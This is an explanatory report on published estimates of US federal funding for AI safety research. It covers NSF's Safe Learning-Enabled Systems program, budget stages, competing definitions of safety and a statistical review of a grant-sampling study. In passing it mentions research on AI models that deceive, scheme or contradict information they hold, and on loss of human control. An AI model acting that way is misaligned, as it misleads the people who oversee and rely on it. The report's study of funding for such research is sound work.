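# Published estimates of United States federal funding for AI safety research

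## The agencies, budget terms and research labels behind the estimates

AI safety research, in the narrow sense, aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. The United States government funds some of it, mostly from budgets for broader purposes, and no official total is known. Think tanks, independent researchers and advocacy groups have made their own estimates, the largest of which is hundreds of times the smallest.

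*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of the field's funding last updated in January 2025, credits the National Science Foundation (NSF) with $10 million a year for 2023 and 2024, all for one program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES). The foundation Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the two-year total, which leaves $7.5 million a year in federal money (calculated here). The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* put NSF's dedicated programs for "trustworthy AI" at around $20 million a year. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) counted only the federal AI Safety Institute and found at most $10 million. The president's 2025 budget requested $3.3 billion for federal AI research of every kind, according to NITRD, the program that coordinates the government's computing research. NITRD's *2020–2024 Progress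 Report*, the government's account of that research, is subtitled "Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence R&D". Taking the subtitle literally and counting the whole request would give a figure about 440 times the $7.5 million estimate (calculated here).

The listed estimates differ because they cover different agencies, use figures from different stages of the budget and define safety differently, not because of arithmetic errors.

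### Who pays

The federal budget has no single line for research. Congress funds it through 9 of the 12 regular spending bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025), so anyone who wants a total has to add it up agency by agency. Four agencies matter most for estimates of AI safety research funding.

NSF funds university research and runs no laboratories of its own. According to its *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024), it gives grants and cooperative agreements to about 3,000 institutions and supplies about a quarter of federal support to universities for basic research. In Federal Budget IQ's breakdown, NSF had the largest planned budget for "core AI" (projects mainly about AI), at $494 million for 2025. Its spending is easy to see because anyone can search its awards by keyword and it does not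 normally fund work that requires security classification. This is probably one reason so many estimates rely on its records.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, buy research by contract. A program manager sets a technical goal and pays several competing teams to reach it within a few years. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, considers both agencies the natural funders of riskier and more ambitious projects with national security uses. Companies get more of this kind of funding. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that academic recipients took about 76 percent of all federal grants between 2017 and May 2023 and industry about 9 percent, but seven of the ten agencies that gave the largest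 share of their grants to industry belonged to the Defense Department. A count of university grants will therefore tend to miss more defense funding than civilian funding.

Defense and intelligence spending is harder to track. DARPA publishes budget figures for its unclassified programs, but IARPA is funded from an intelligence budget for which the government discloses little more than the total. Federal News Network reported around 2019 that the Defense Department kept its overall AI spending classified.

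The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, does much of its work in house. Its laboratories develop tests, measurements and voluntary standards, and a bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) lists AI testing, security, robustness and interpretability among the subjects for this work. NIST also houses the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Because in-house work produces no grant abstracts, outsiders can see how much money Congress gave a laboratory or program but can only guess how many staff hours went to safety.

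### One grant, several figures

A research dollar passes through several legal stages, and each stage has its own number.

An authorization is a law that permits a program and often names a sum for it. Under the law that set up the national AI initiative, for example, NIST's contribution was meant to rise to $93 million by fiscal year 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). (A fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends.) The authorized sum is a ceiling or a goal, not money NIST can spend. The budget request is what the president asks Congress to provide, and it can differ greatly from what Congress provides. NSF received about $8.8 billion for each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026, Tech Policy Press reported, while the president's request for 2027 is $4.0 billion.

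*The Appropriations Process*, a guide to congressional practice, describes an appropriation as a provision of law that lets agencies make commitments the Treasury must pay. An obligation is one of these commitments, such as a signed grant. If the agency does not commit the money in time, often within one or several years, the money lapses. The last step is the outlay, for which the Congressional Budget Office gives the example of an agency depositing grant funds in a recipient's account.

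Consider an invented grant. The president requests $5 million for a new NSF program on reliable machine learning. Congress provides $3 million, and NSF puts all of it into one award, $3 million over three years, to a university team. (In reality Congress appropriates to large accounts and the agency divides up most of the money. The invented program has its own line so that the trail stays visible.)

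The amount NSF obligates in the first year depends on the type of grant. Under a standard grant, NSF agrees to the full level of support at the outset, so it obligates the whole $3 million in year one. Under a continuing grant, it commits money for an initial period, usually a year, and states that it intends to add more. NSF's *Chapter VI*, the part of its rules that deals with awards, gives these yearly increments priority over new proposals and describes cuts to them as rare. The increments still depend on available funds and an approved annual report.

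The university spends the grant on its own schedule. Suppose it hires late and draws only $0.6 million in the first year. It can extend the grant once, by up to 12 months, without asking for more money. If it does, it draws the last $0.4 million in year four.

| Invented $3 million grant, in $ millions | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations, standard grant | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
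| Obligations, continuing grant | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Outlays | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Estimates of this project's first-year funding could therefore be $5 million based on the request, $3 million based on the appropriation or new awards, $1 million if the award is spread over its term, or $0.6 million based on cash paid out. In the second year, a tally of new awards includes $0 for the project, although the team is still working on it.

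Whether agencies should pay for grants up front or year by year is now debated. ACT for NIH's *Increased Use of Multi-Year Funding Reduces Chances of Research Ideas Being Funded* (2025) gives an example in which the National Institutes of Health commits the full cost of a $2 million grant in its first year, leaving no money for three others. Grant Witness (2026), which tracks changes to federal grants, argues that a rapid shift to this "forward funding" at NSF cuts the number of awards while spending appears level. If so, two years with identical obligations can represent quite different amounts of research, and a flat estimate of safety funding is weak evidence that the field stayed the same size.

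### What the labels cover

The other source of disagreement is vocabulary. Robustness is a system's technical ability to keep working when its inputs are unfamiliar or somebody has tampered with them. Security concerns adversaries more generally. Kraprayoon's examples include protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft and guarding the hardware supply chain.

"Trustworthy AI" is the federal umbrella term, and it covers more than safety. NIST describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy and fair, and the Federation of American Scientists adopted this wording. "AI assurance", the usual term in defense and intelligence, means research and testing that would justify confidence in a system's behavior. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, an advocacy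 piece for federal funding, says that assurance draws on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack) and alignment (getting a system to do what its designers intend).

Much the same research can appear under several of these names. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate topics in "AI reliability and security". One of the highest-rated was evaluating AI models for deception and scheming, which is close to the center of safety in the narrow sense. The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, a Senate bill, would set up prize competitions for interpretability and adversarial robustness under the word "reliable". A search for "safety" in the titles of programs and bills would miss both this bill and the survey's topic area.

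The table applies each definition to three sample projects. In the first, a team protects an image classifier from altered inputs, such as a photograph of a stop sign with a few pixels changed so that the software reads it as a speed limit sign. The second team develops a way to train a model on hospital records without exposing any patient's data. The third builds a test that detects when a language model gives answers that contradict information it holds.

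| Label | Altered images | Privacy-preserving training | Detecting deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, narrow sense | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Robustness | Yes | No | No |
| Security | Yes | Arguable | Only in broad agendas |
| AI assurance | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Trustworthy AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top row is the best documented. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted tens of thousands of conference papers with the help of language models and wrote down their rules for hard cases. Deception is a subtopic of safety, but similar projects on robustness or privacy can fall into different categories. Robustness of a narrow vision model goes under reliability, while defending a large language model against adversarial inputs counts as safety. Privacy-preserving learning goes under ethics, but an attack that extracts training data from a large language model is also counted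 as safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* also uses a narrow definition, but it lists adversarial robustness among the safety topics that NSF's program covers, so it could count the vision model work that *Whose Safety?* excludes.

If each of the three projects received the $3 million standard grant from the earlier example, a count of trustworthy AI research would total $9 million in new obligations. A strict count of safety research, measured by cash paid out, would total $0.6 million in the first year. The first figure is fifteen times the second (calculated here), though both counts start from the same three grants and everyone agrees on the grants' details.

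### The dispute over narrow and wide definitions

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs, on the grounds that work on risks from advanced AI is more neglected and matters more in the long run. A separate number is useful even to readers who doubt that ranking, because growth in privacy research can raise a wide total by tens of millions of dollars with nothing added for work on loss of control. A legislator who took that total as a measure of preparedness would be badly misled. Silva and Oduro criticize the narrow definition, but for a similar reason they keep general reliability work in its own class, so that ordinary improvements don't count as safety.

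A narrow definition needs a boundary that other people can identify. O'Brien and colleagues set one by defining severe harm as the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact. They also left out governance and research on AI's social setting to limit their survey to technical work, not because they judged those subjects unimportant.

The practical argument for a wide definition is that the same methods can serve different purposes. A technique for explaining why software ranks one résumé above another may later help someone inspect a far more capable system. The choice of definition can greatly change an estimate. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts academia's annual contribution to safety at $220,000 if only academics with ties to effective altruism (the philanthropic movement behind much of the field's private funding) are counted, and at up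 to $64 million if other academics' work is included. Its final estimate of about $1 million is based far more on judgment about relevance than on measurement. A wide count also fits the way agencies describe their own programs, while a narrow one requires someone to re-sort the grants by hand.

Silva and Oduro object that the narrow definition treats threats to humanity in general as catastrophe and harm to Black communities as mere bias. Of the 2,182 safety papers they identified at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Researchers had found that toxicity filters and alignment training, both safety measures, can harm speakers of African American English, but published those findings as ethics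 research.

Some of this follows from the sorting rules, which put most work on social bias in the ethics class, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge. So they also checked the vocabulary of every abstract, whatever its class, and found that only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described the harm in safety terms. This is stronger evidence, though it is based only on titles and abstracts. Because the check covers conference papers rather than federal grants, it is relevant to what "safety" should mean but provides little evidence of where the money went.

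Narrow definitions are usually defended on the grounds that they single out the gravest harms, and the objection exposes a weakness in that defense. Silva and Oduro cite a deployed health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Across a large enough hospital system, an error like that could conceivably cause more than 100 deaths, the threshold that O'Brien and colleagues set. A narrow count would exclude it anyway, because such counts cover only advanced AI systems. Someone who wants to know whether the government is preparing for loss of control has good reason to keep that restriction, but should not present the result as federal spending against serious harm from AI. Separate subtotals would serve both sides better than a single sum. The Federation of American Scientists partly did this by reporting fairness, privacy and interpretability separately, although it combined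 safety and robustness in one category.

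## Counting only NSF programs dedicated to safety

The quickest way to estimate federal spending on AI safety research is to add up the budgets of NSF programs whose stated purpose is safety. This avoids having to judge thousands of grant abstracts, and anyone can check the total against NSF's own notices. The estimate can be too low because it omits safety projects that NSF funds through general programs. Counting every project in a dedicated program as safety research, regardless of what it studies, can also make the estimate too high.

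Taken literally, the method yields a list with one entry, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES).

### Two rounds of grants

NSF opened SLES on 27 February 2023 with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. This followed a year of negotiation, according to the forum post *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*. A learning-enabled system is any system that uses machine learning. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), gives examples from medicine, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines.

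NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024 on about nine standard grants a year. At each deadline, it expected to fund at most five "Foundation" projects, with up to $800,000 each over three years, and at most four "Synergy" projects, with up to $1.5 million each over four years. Nine awards at these maximum amounts would total $10 million (calculated here).

Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their whole system, why that property mattered, and under which assumptions about the environment it would hold. They also had to propose a technique for determining the extent to which the system had the property, and a plan to validate the technique. NSF accepted both mathematical proof and careful experiment. Synergy teams had to run experiments on a real learning-enabled system, and NSF would return their proposals without review if they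 lacked a plan for these experiments.

NSF ruled out projects that make a system safer only by making it more accurate on standard tasks. It also ruled out research whose purpose is to secure systems against adversaries. The second exclusion matters for the estimates because *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists adversarial robustness among the expected topics of SLES. The boundary is blurry, since NSF accepted "robustness" as a notion of safety and a researcher may attack a model just to find its weak points.

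Two passages in the call come close to safety in the narrow sense, though NSF made neither a condition of funding. NSF lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures that developers must prevent, and it suggests that safety may sometimes require reverse-engineering a model's internal logic.

The first round went slightly over plan, with NSF giving $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each (calculated here). The second and last deadline was 16 January 2024, and records of the resulting awards are more scattered. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* received $1,499,417 starting in August 2024, just under the ceiling. Georgia Tech received $400,000 for work on drones and other autonomous machines, according to its article *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve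 Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, lists a grant of $439,425 for 2024 to 2027.

These three awards total about $2.3 million (calculated here), but there were clearly more. At a meeting of SLES investigators in February 2025, 21 investigators gave short talks. About nine of the talks on the agenda, the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, match no project on NSF's first-round list (counted here). NSF had also planned nine awards for the year. The usual figure of $10 million for 2024 is therefore plausible, but it is a planned budget, not a sum of awards.

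Even a careful sum of the second round could be wrong for two reasons. First, universities that work together may submit separate proposals and hold separate awards, so Georgia Tech's $400,000 probably leaves out the share of its partner at Cornell. Second, an award may start outside the fiscal year for which NSF budgeted it. CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, a listing of recent awards, gives 1 October 2024 as the start of both the Georgia Tech project and a Purdue project on self-driving cars. That is the first day of fiscal year 2025, so a tally by start date would put both awards in the wrong year.

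NSF designed *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* to run for two fiscal years and now lists it as archived. Under the dedicated-program method, new NSF funding for AI safety research therefore drops to zero after the second round, although several teams have funding until September 2027. A possible successor is AI Forge, a joint forum of DARPA and NSF that, according to the grant-advice company Granted AI, was due to launch in summer 2026.

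### What the projects study

Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania won one of the first-round awards. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes how they train a robot under varied conditions before deployment and search for the worst case it is likely to meet. After deployment, the robot monitors itself for situations outside its training, and the researchers use the data it collects there in the next round of design. They also want a theory of which data are most useful, since a four-legged robot learns far more about safety from one slip on a patch of oil than from hours of walking on flat ground. They plan to test the method in a search-and-rescue exercise over unpredictable terrain.

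This is safety engineering, but it is very different from preventing the loss of control over advanced AI. Matni told Mallon, "I'm okay with losing a few robots", as long as the robot eventually succeeds. The loop works because a laboratory can recover from its failures and learn from them, while people who use the narrow definition worry mostly about a single failure that nobody could recover from.

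The Utah project is much closer. Brown (2025), in *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, frames it around "The Alignment Problem", which he describes as how to get AI systems to do what people actually want. The system learns from human feedback, such as demonstrations of a task, and infers a reward function, the score it then tries to maximize. Many reward functions can fit the same feedback, and a system that picks the wrong one may do something nobody wanted. Brown's first goal is a probabilistic bound on this risk, roughly a guarantee that, with say 95 percent probability, the learned behavior scores within a certain amount of the best possible. The second is a set of "unit tests", quick checks of whether a system's reward and behavior match what a person intended. The third is a way to choose actions that remain acceptable while the reward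 is still uncertain.

Nearly every narrow definition of AI safety would cover the question. Whether the setting qualifies is more debatable, because the related paper that Brown highlights was a best-paper finalist at a human-robot interaction conference, and a bound that holds for a robot arm may be hard to obtain for a large language model.

Harvard's first-round project, *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, directly concerns models like ChatGPT. NSF says the project aims for mathematical assurance that AI systems will not stray from their intended behavior, and by that description it belongs in any narrow count. But the Harvard speaker on the ASSET Center agenda talked about the impossibility of strong watermarking, meaning hidden marks that reliably identify AI-generated content. Watermarking mainly defends against deception by people who use AI, so someone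 counting strictly might classify it as work on disinformation.

The robot project is more typical of the program than the other two. Of the 11 first-round projects, only Harvard's and one by UCLA and the University of Illinois are clearly about generative AI, based on this report's reading of NSF's summaries. If both received the average award, they account for about $2 million of the $10.9 million (calculated here). A broader count could include Wisconsin's work on detecting unfamiliar data, which would apply to many kinds of model. Most of the others deal with vehicles, robots, power systems or methods for controlling them.

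The investigators' account is consistent with this count. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of the February 2025 meeting organized by Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania, traces the program's origin to autonomous systems for control and robotics. According to the report, most SLES investigators come from control theory, cyber-physical systems (computers that run physical machinery) or formal methods (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification). The organizers invited outside specialists in language models and learning theory because they considered those fields critical to safety too.

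### Taking out the philanthropic money

SLES had a two-year budget of $20 million, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The other $15 million was federal money, which gives the estimate of $7.5 million a year. That is about 1.2 percent (calculated here) of the $635.65 million that NSF says it planned for AI research of all kinds in fiscal year 2024.

The subtraction is correct only if the $5 million was part of the $20 million, which is very likely. The call lists $20 million in total for proposals, and Open Philanthropy describes its grant as money that NSF would regrant to research projects. NSF also told grantees to acknowledge that the two partners had provided some of their funding, so the amounts in award notices include both federal and private money.

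There is probably no second contribution to subtract for Good Ventures. The foundation's website presents its grants as ones that Open Philanthropy recommended, as in *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*, which suggests that the $5 million is their joint contribution.

The annual figure of $7.5 million is less reliable than the two-year figure because it is an average, and the federal cost of each year may have differed from it. The federal share of the first round was $8.4 million if NSF used half of the donation in each round, or $5.9 million if it used all of the donation in the first round (both calculated here). The annual figure also measures commitments rather than research under way. Spread evenly over three years, the federal money for both rounds would support about $5 million of work a year while the two groups of projects overlap (calculated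 here).

Subtracting the private donation gives the right figure for what taxpayers spend, but the full $10 million a year is better for a study of how much research the government directs. NSF ran the peer review and made every award decision, while the partners could only observe the process and read unattributed reviews and project reports. NSF also barred the partners' employees from taking part in proposals. The federal $15 million may still have depended on the private $5 million, since *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research* calls Open Philanthropy's support essential to creating the opportunity.

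### McAleese's $11 million

Stephen McAleese wrote *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* in 2023 mainly to help people find money for safety work, and federal spending is a secondary topic. He uses the narrow definition and takes most of his numbers from philanthropic funds' grant databases.

Universities have no such database, so McAleese built a model in Guesstimate, a tool that calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Its range of $220,000 to $64 million a year is so wide because universities do much work on neighboring topics such as transparency and robustness, and there is no agreed way to decide how much of it helps with advanced AI. If universities spent a hypothetical $640 million a year on such topics, two people looking at the same grants could arrive at $64 million or $640,000, depending on whether they considered a tenth or a thousandth of the spending relevant.

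McAleese chose a deliberately conservative best guess of about $1 million, below the geometric mean of his range, which is about $3.8 million (calculated here). He then added NSF's $10 million for a total of $11 million for 2023.

McAleese mentions the $5 million from Open Philanthropy but includes it in his NSF total, which falls to $8.5 million without it (calculated here). Open Philanthropy classifies the donation under risks from advanced AI, so he may also have counted it in his figure for the foundation, although he removed a similar overlap between two philanthropic funds.

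Of the $8.5 million, only the $7.5 million for SLES can go into a US federal total. McAleese does not separate US grants from foreign ones, or government money from other money, in the remaining $1 million. The academic groups he names include some at Cambridge and at Charles University in Prague, and he discusses British research funding alongside American.

McAleese's best guess is low because he is "pretty sure" that effective altruist funds such as Open Philanthropy pay for most of the academic safety groups he lists. For some groups this is well documented. McAleese cites an $11 million grant over five years to CHAI, a center for safety research at Berkeley. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy also recommended $1 million over two years for a Harvard group that studies whether language models form internal models of their users and of themselves. Other philanthropists have since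 joined in. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) reports a $10 million Schmidt Sciences program for 27 safety projects. This program supports the idea that philanthropy funds safety research, but not that the money comes from effective altruists.

The opposing evidence comes from researchers who are not on McAleese's list. Besides his SLES award, Brown received $100,000 from the Army Research Lab for work on machine learning guided by several people at once, and $48,760 from a federal program that provides AI research resources. Outside SLES, NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for a platform that lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. The project also covers social impacts, and not everyone will count all of it as safety. But even if only a tenth of it qualified and the money lasted five years, the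 grant would add $180,000 a year (calculated here), nearly as much as the low end of McAleese's range.

The premise may be true of the groups McAleese had in mind without supporting his conclusion. Groups that identify with the safety field are the most likely to have approached its philanthropic funders. Academics who study alignment or interpretability under another name, with ordinary federal grants, would not appear on a list made from inside the field. His $1 million estimate is probably too low for academic work that meets his definition, but one large grant and one researcher's funding record are not enough to determine by how much.

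### Would NSF money reach the right research?

Before SLES existed, people in the safety field disagreed about whether they should want NSF funding. In January 2022, NSF was collecting ideas for its Convergence Accelerator, a separate program that picks a few topics at a time. In *Action*, Murphy (2022) urged readers to coordinate replies proposing AI safety. The idea came from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had received NSF funding for disinformation research and believed that a similar campaign had led NSF to choose disinformation as a topic for 2021, worth $9 million.

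One commenter under *Action* was pessimistic about the resulting grants, warning that NSF's reviewers might have good credentials but a poor grasp of the problem. Applications take a long time to write and NSF takes more than six months to decide on them, so the commenter expected the best safety researchers to stay with philanthropic funders, who were already struggling to find enough good applicants. The money would then go to established academics in related fields who could describe their existing work as safety research. Another commenter, Habryka, expected NSF's involvement to do net harm. He had spoken to several people who took government grants and thought all of them regretted it because the funding had distorted their research. He also feared that prestigious research on the dangers of advanced AI could encourage an arms race to build it.

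Supporters accepted that some money would be wasted but thought the useful part would be worth it. They pointed out that the federal government's 2019 AI research plan already discussed misspecified goals and long-term value alignment, so officials had some familiarity with the subject. One proposal under *Action* was to ask NSF to fund a topic too specific to be diluted, such as interpretability research. Supporters also warned that the abundance of philanthropic money might not last. The post *AI safety orgs should apply for government grants* encourages university researchers to seek NSF and European funding, also in the hope of educating officials.

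SLES opened a year later, and its awards allow a partial check of the pessimists' predictions. The pessimists were largely right about who would receive the money, since established academics from control theory and formal methods won most of it. They were less right about the reason, because few of these researchers needed to relabel their work. *Science of Safe AI* explains that safety in control engineering has long meant keeping a system within a set of states that engineers know to be safe. A robot that stays away from the ceiling is safe in this sense. NSF used a word with an older and wider meaning than the one its philanthropic partners cared most about, and researchers from the older field applied.

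The supporters had the stronger argument about money. Habryka saw no substantial chance that funding would stop being abundant within a few years. Ten months later, the FTX Future Fund closed when its parent company went bankrupt. By McAleese's estimate, the fund had given safety projects about $32 million that year. Habryka's claim about regretful grantees is harder to assess because he gave no names or details. The Utah award is a clear counterexample to the fear that NSF could not recognize alignment research, though one small grant does not show what a typical panel would do.

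After the program launched, the post *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research* said that NSF had excluded work with high "capabilities externalities", meaning research that makes AI more powerful as a side effect. A commenter replied that NSF had excluded only projects whose safety benefit comes from better performance on standard measures. On this reading, a project that gave a model more awareness of its own situation could still qualify. The commenter's reading fits the wording of the call better. The program's rules therefore give no basis for discounting federal safety spending to account for such side effects.

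### Programs on fairness and trustworthiness

A count that includes programs dedicated to trustworthy AI, and not only to safety, would add at least two more at NSF. These are Fairness in AI, which NSF ran with Amazon, and the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, which NSF funds with NIST. McAleese's definition excludes fairness, so the first program adds nothing to a narrow count, and the second adds at most the part of its work that concerns advanced AI.

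Like Open Philanthropy's contribution, Amazon's is private and doesn't count as federal funding. NIST's contribution is federal and does count, but adding NIST's own budget later could count it twice. The Federation of American Scientists' figure of around $20 million a year for dedicated programs uses this wider label. It is higher than $7.5 million because it includes more programs, so the difference is not evidence that NSF spent more on safety in the narrow sense.

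## Classifying NSF grants one by one

Counting only SLES leaves out awards such as Northeastern University's $9 million language-model platform. Including them means reading what each of NSF's AI grants is for and adding up the relevant ones.

In *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists classified a sample of grants from fiscal years 2018 to 2022 to estimate what share of AI money in NSF's computing directorate (CISE) went to trustworthy AI. It chose CISE because the directorate funds most of NSF's AI research. The sample contains no SLES grants because the period ended before SLES opened.

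### Search, sample and sort

The authors searched NSF's public award database for CISE grants that mention artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing or reinforcement learning, or their usual abbreviations. They kept the search broad to miss as few AI grants as possible, accepting that it would also return many that only touch on AI. It returned about 1,000 grants for each year. They randomly selected 100 from each year, which left 500 of roughly 5,000.

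They read the title and abstract of each of the 500 grants, marked those not focused on AI as "other", and set them aside. Every remaining grant got a primary research direction, and some also got a second or third.

| Direction | What it covers | Example in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness/safety | Reliability in unfamiliar conditions or under attack | Training data that steers a vision model away from coincidental patterns |
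| Interpretability | Understanding how a model reaches its decisions | Finding which features of a résumé raise its score in a ranking program |
| Fairness | Less biased models | "Training out" racial or gender bias |
| Privacy | Less intrusive models | An algorithm that learns without private data |
| Capabilities | Better performance, and shared resources such as computing clusters | A model that sets a record on a vision benchmark |
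| Applications | Existing AI methods used in another field | Machine learning to test a hypothesis about climate |

The first four directions count as trustworthy AI. In most years, grants whose primary direction was one of these four received about 10 to 15 percent of the AI money. Robustness and safety received about 6 percent, and interpretability and fairness about 2 percent each. Over the whole period, about 18 percent of the money went to projects with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI.

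Privacy research grew the most, but *Trust Issues* gives two sets of figures for the growth. According to its summary, the share rose from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. According to its findings, it rose from under 1 percent in 2018 to over 6 percent in 2022. Only the starting points are compatible. The lower end point fits the other results slightly better, because 5 percent for privacy plus the usual 10 percent for the other three directions makes 15 percent, the top of the reported range. With either set of figures, privacy alone should have raised the trustworthy total by about five points, yet *Trust Issues* found no trend in the total. Another direction may have shrunk, or chance variation in the samples may have hidden the increase.

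The robustness figure is the closest match to safety in the narrow sense, but it is too broad because it includes work on image classifiers, which only some narrow definitions count. The sample also ends two months before the release of ChatGPT, so few of the grants can have concerned the kind of system that most worries people who use the narrow definition. Some interpretability grants may also belong in a narrow count. If every robustness and interpretability grant qualified, the share would be at most 8 percent, and the true narrow share could be a small fraction of that.

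### From shares to dollars

The Federation of American Scientists puts NSF's funding for AI research at nearly $800 million a year. The table applies the study's shares to that amount and to the $494 million that NSF planned for core AI in 2025, according to the government-wide AI budget.

| Direction (share of AI money) | Of $800 million | Of $494 million |
|---|---|---|
| All trustworthy AI, primary aim (10–15%) | $80–120 million | $49–74 million |
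| All trustworthy AI, including partial aims (18%) | $144 million | $89 million |
| Robustness/safety (6%) | $48 million | $30 million |
| Interpretability (2%) | $16 million | $10 million |
| Fairness (2%) | $16 million | $10 million |
| Privacy in 2022 (5–6%) | $40–48 million | $25–30 million |

All the dollar amounts in the table are this report's calculations. The study reports shares because it was designed to examine how NSF prioritizes trustworthy AI relative to other AI research.

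*Trust Issues* cites the $20 million estimate for dedicated programs to show how small they are, at about 2.5 percent of NSF's AI funding (calculated here). The hand sort found four to six times that amount of trustworthy AI research, so general programs would have funded $60 million to $100 million of it a year (calculated here). Dedicated programs were probably even smaller in the sampled years, 2018 to 2022, and general programs' share of the research larger, because the study counts SLES as a dedicated program. SLES opened only after 2022, and its planned budget equals half of the $20 million.

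Using the $494 million base lowers every estimate by 38 percent (calculated here), even though the research is the same. Applying the shares to core AI somewhat understates the result, because many of the study's "applications" grants are mainly about another field and so fall outside core AI. If applications made up a quarter of the AI money in the sample, for instance, robustness would account for 8 percent of the rest, or about $40 million of the core budget instead of $30 million (calculated here).

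A wider definition of AI funding raises the estimate instead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, counts $5.05 billion in federal AI-related grants in 2024 and attributes 37.6 percent of it to NSF. That is $1.9 billion, and 6 percent of it is $114 million (both calculated here). This is a poor estimate of safety funding because the 6 percent came from a narrower set of grants. The wider set must include many projects that merely use AI, and few of those study robustness.

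The $800 million conversion also applies shares from one directorate, CISE, to all of NSF. Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023), in *Spurring Science*, the CSET study of federal grants, counted 8,800 AI grants from NSF between January 2017 and May 2023, or nearly 1,400 a year (calculated here). The CISE search returned only about 1,000 a year, many of them not really about AI. The two studies define AI differently, but the gap suggests that other directorates make hundreds of AI grants a year. A biologist or geologist with an AI grant is usually applying existing methods, so the trustworthy share is probably lower across NSF than in CISE. NSF's engineering directorate could be an exception, because many SLES investigators came from control theory and robotics.

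### How much of the variation is chance

*Trust Issues* sampled 100 grants a year but set some aside as "other". It does not report how many AI grants remained, so the calculations here assume 60 a year, or 300 in all. The paper links to the sorted sample, so readers can replace this assumption with a count.

The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *n* grants is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 60 grants and a share of 12.5 percent, the middle of the study's range, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points. Roughly 95 percent of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the margin is 8.4 points either way. The table shows how the margin changes with the assumption (all calculated here).

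| AI grants left per year | Trustworthy AI (12.5%), one year | Robustness (6%), one year | Robustness (6%), five years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±10.2 points | ±7.4 points | ±3.3 points |
| 60 | ±8.4 points | ±6.0 points | ±2.7 points |
| 80 | ±7.2 points | ±5.2 points | ±2.3 points |

The differences between years are well within these margins. If the true share had stayed at exactly 12.5 percent, the highest and lowest of five yearly samples of 60 grants would typically have differed by about 10 points (calculated here). The study's usual range spans only 5 points, so the authors were right not to offer an explanation for the yearly changes.

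The same margins of error weaken the finding that NSF's emphasis did not change. The authors contrast the flat share with a series of federal strategies, from 2016 onward, that called for more trustworthy AI. But the shares in two single years would have to differ by about 12 percentage points (calculated here) before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the share could have nearly doubled without the study detecting it. The authors claim only that there were no dramatic shifts, which is about as much as the data can support.

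The rise in privacy research is also less certain than it looks. With 60 AI grants a year, a 6 percent share is about four grants, and the 2018 share is one small grant. If the true share were the same in both years, a split at least as uneven as one to four would still occur by chance more than a third of the time (calculated here). According to the study, the growth began around fiscal year 2020, so it probably does not depend on the last year alone. It is still the most believable trend in the data, though its size is very uncertain.

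All these margins count every grant equally, while *Trust Issues* reports shares of money, and grants differ greatly in size. Stanford HAI found that federal AI-related grants since 2013 averaged about $710,000 with a median of $304,000, which suggests that a few very large awards pull up the average. If a year's sample had included a $9 million award like Northeastern's and 59 grants of average size, that award would have made up about 18 percent of the AI money in the sample (calculated here), more than the study's usual figure for all trustworthy AI.

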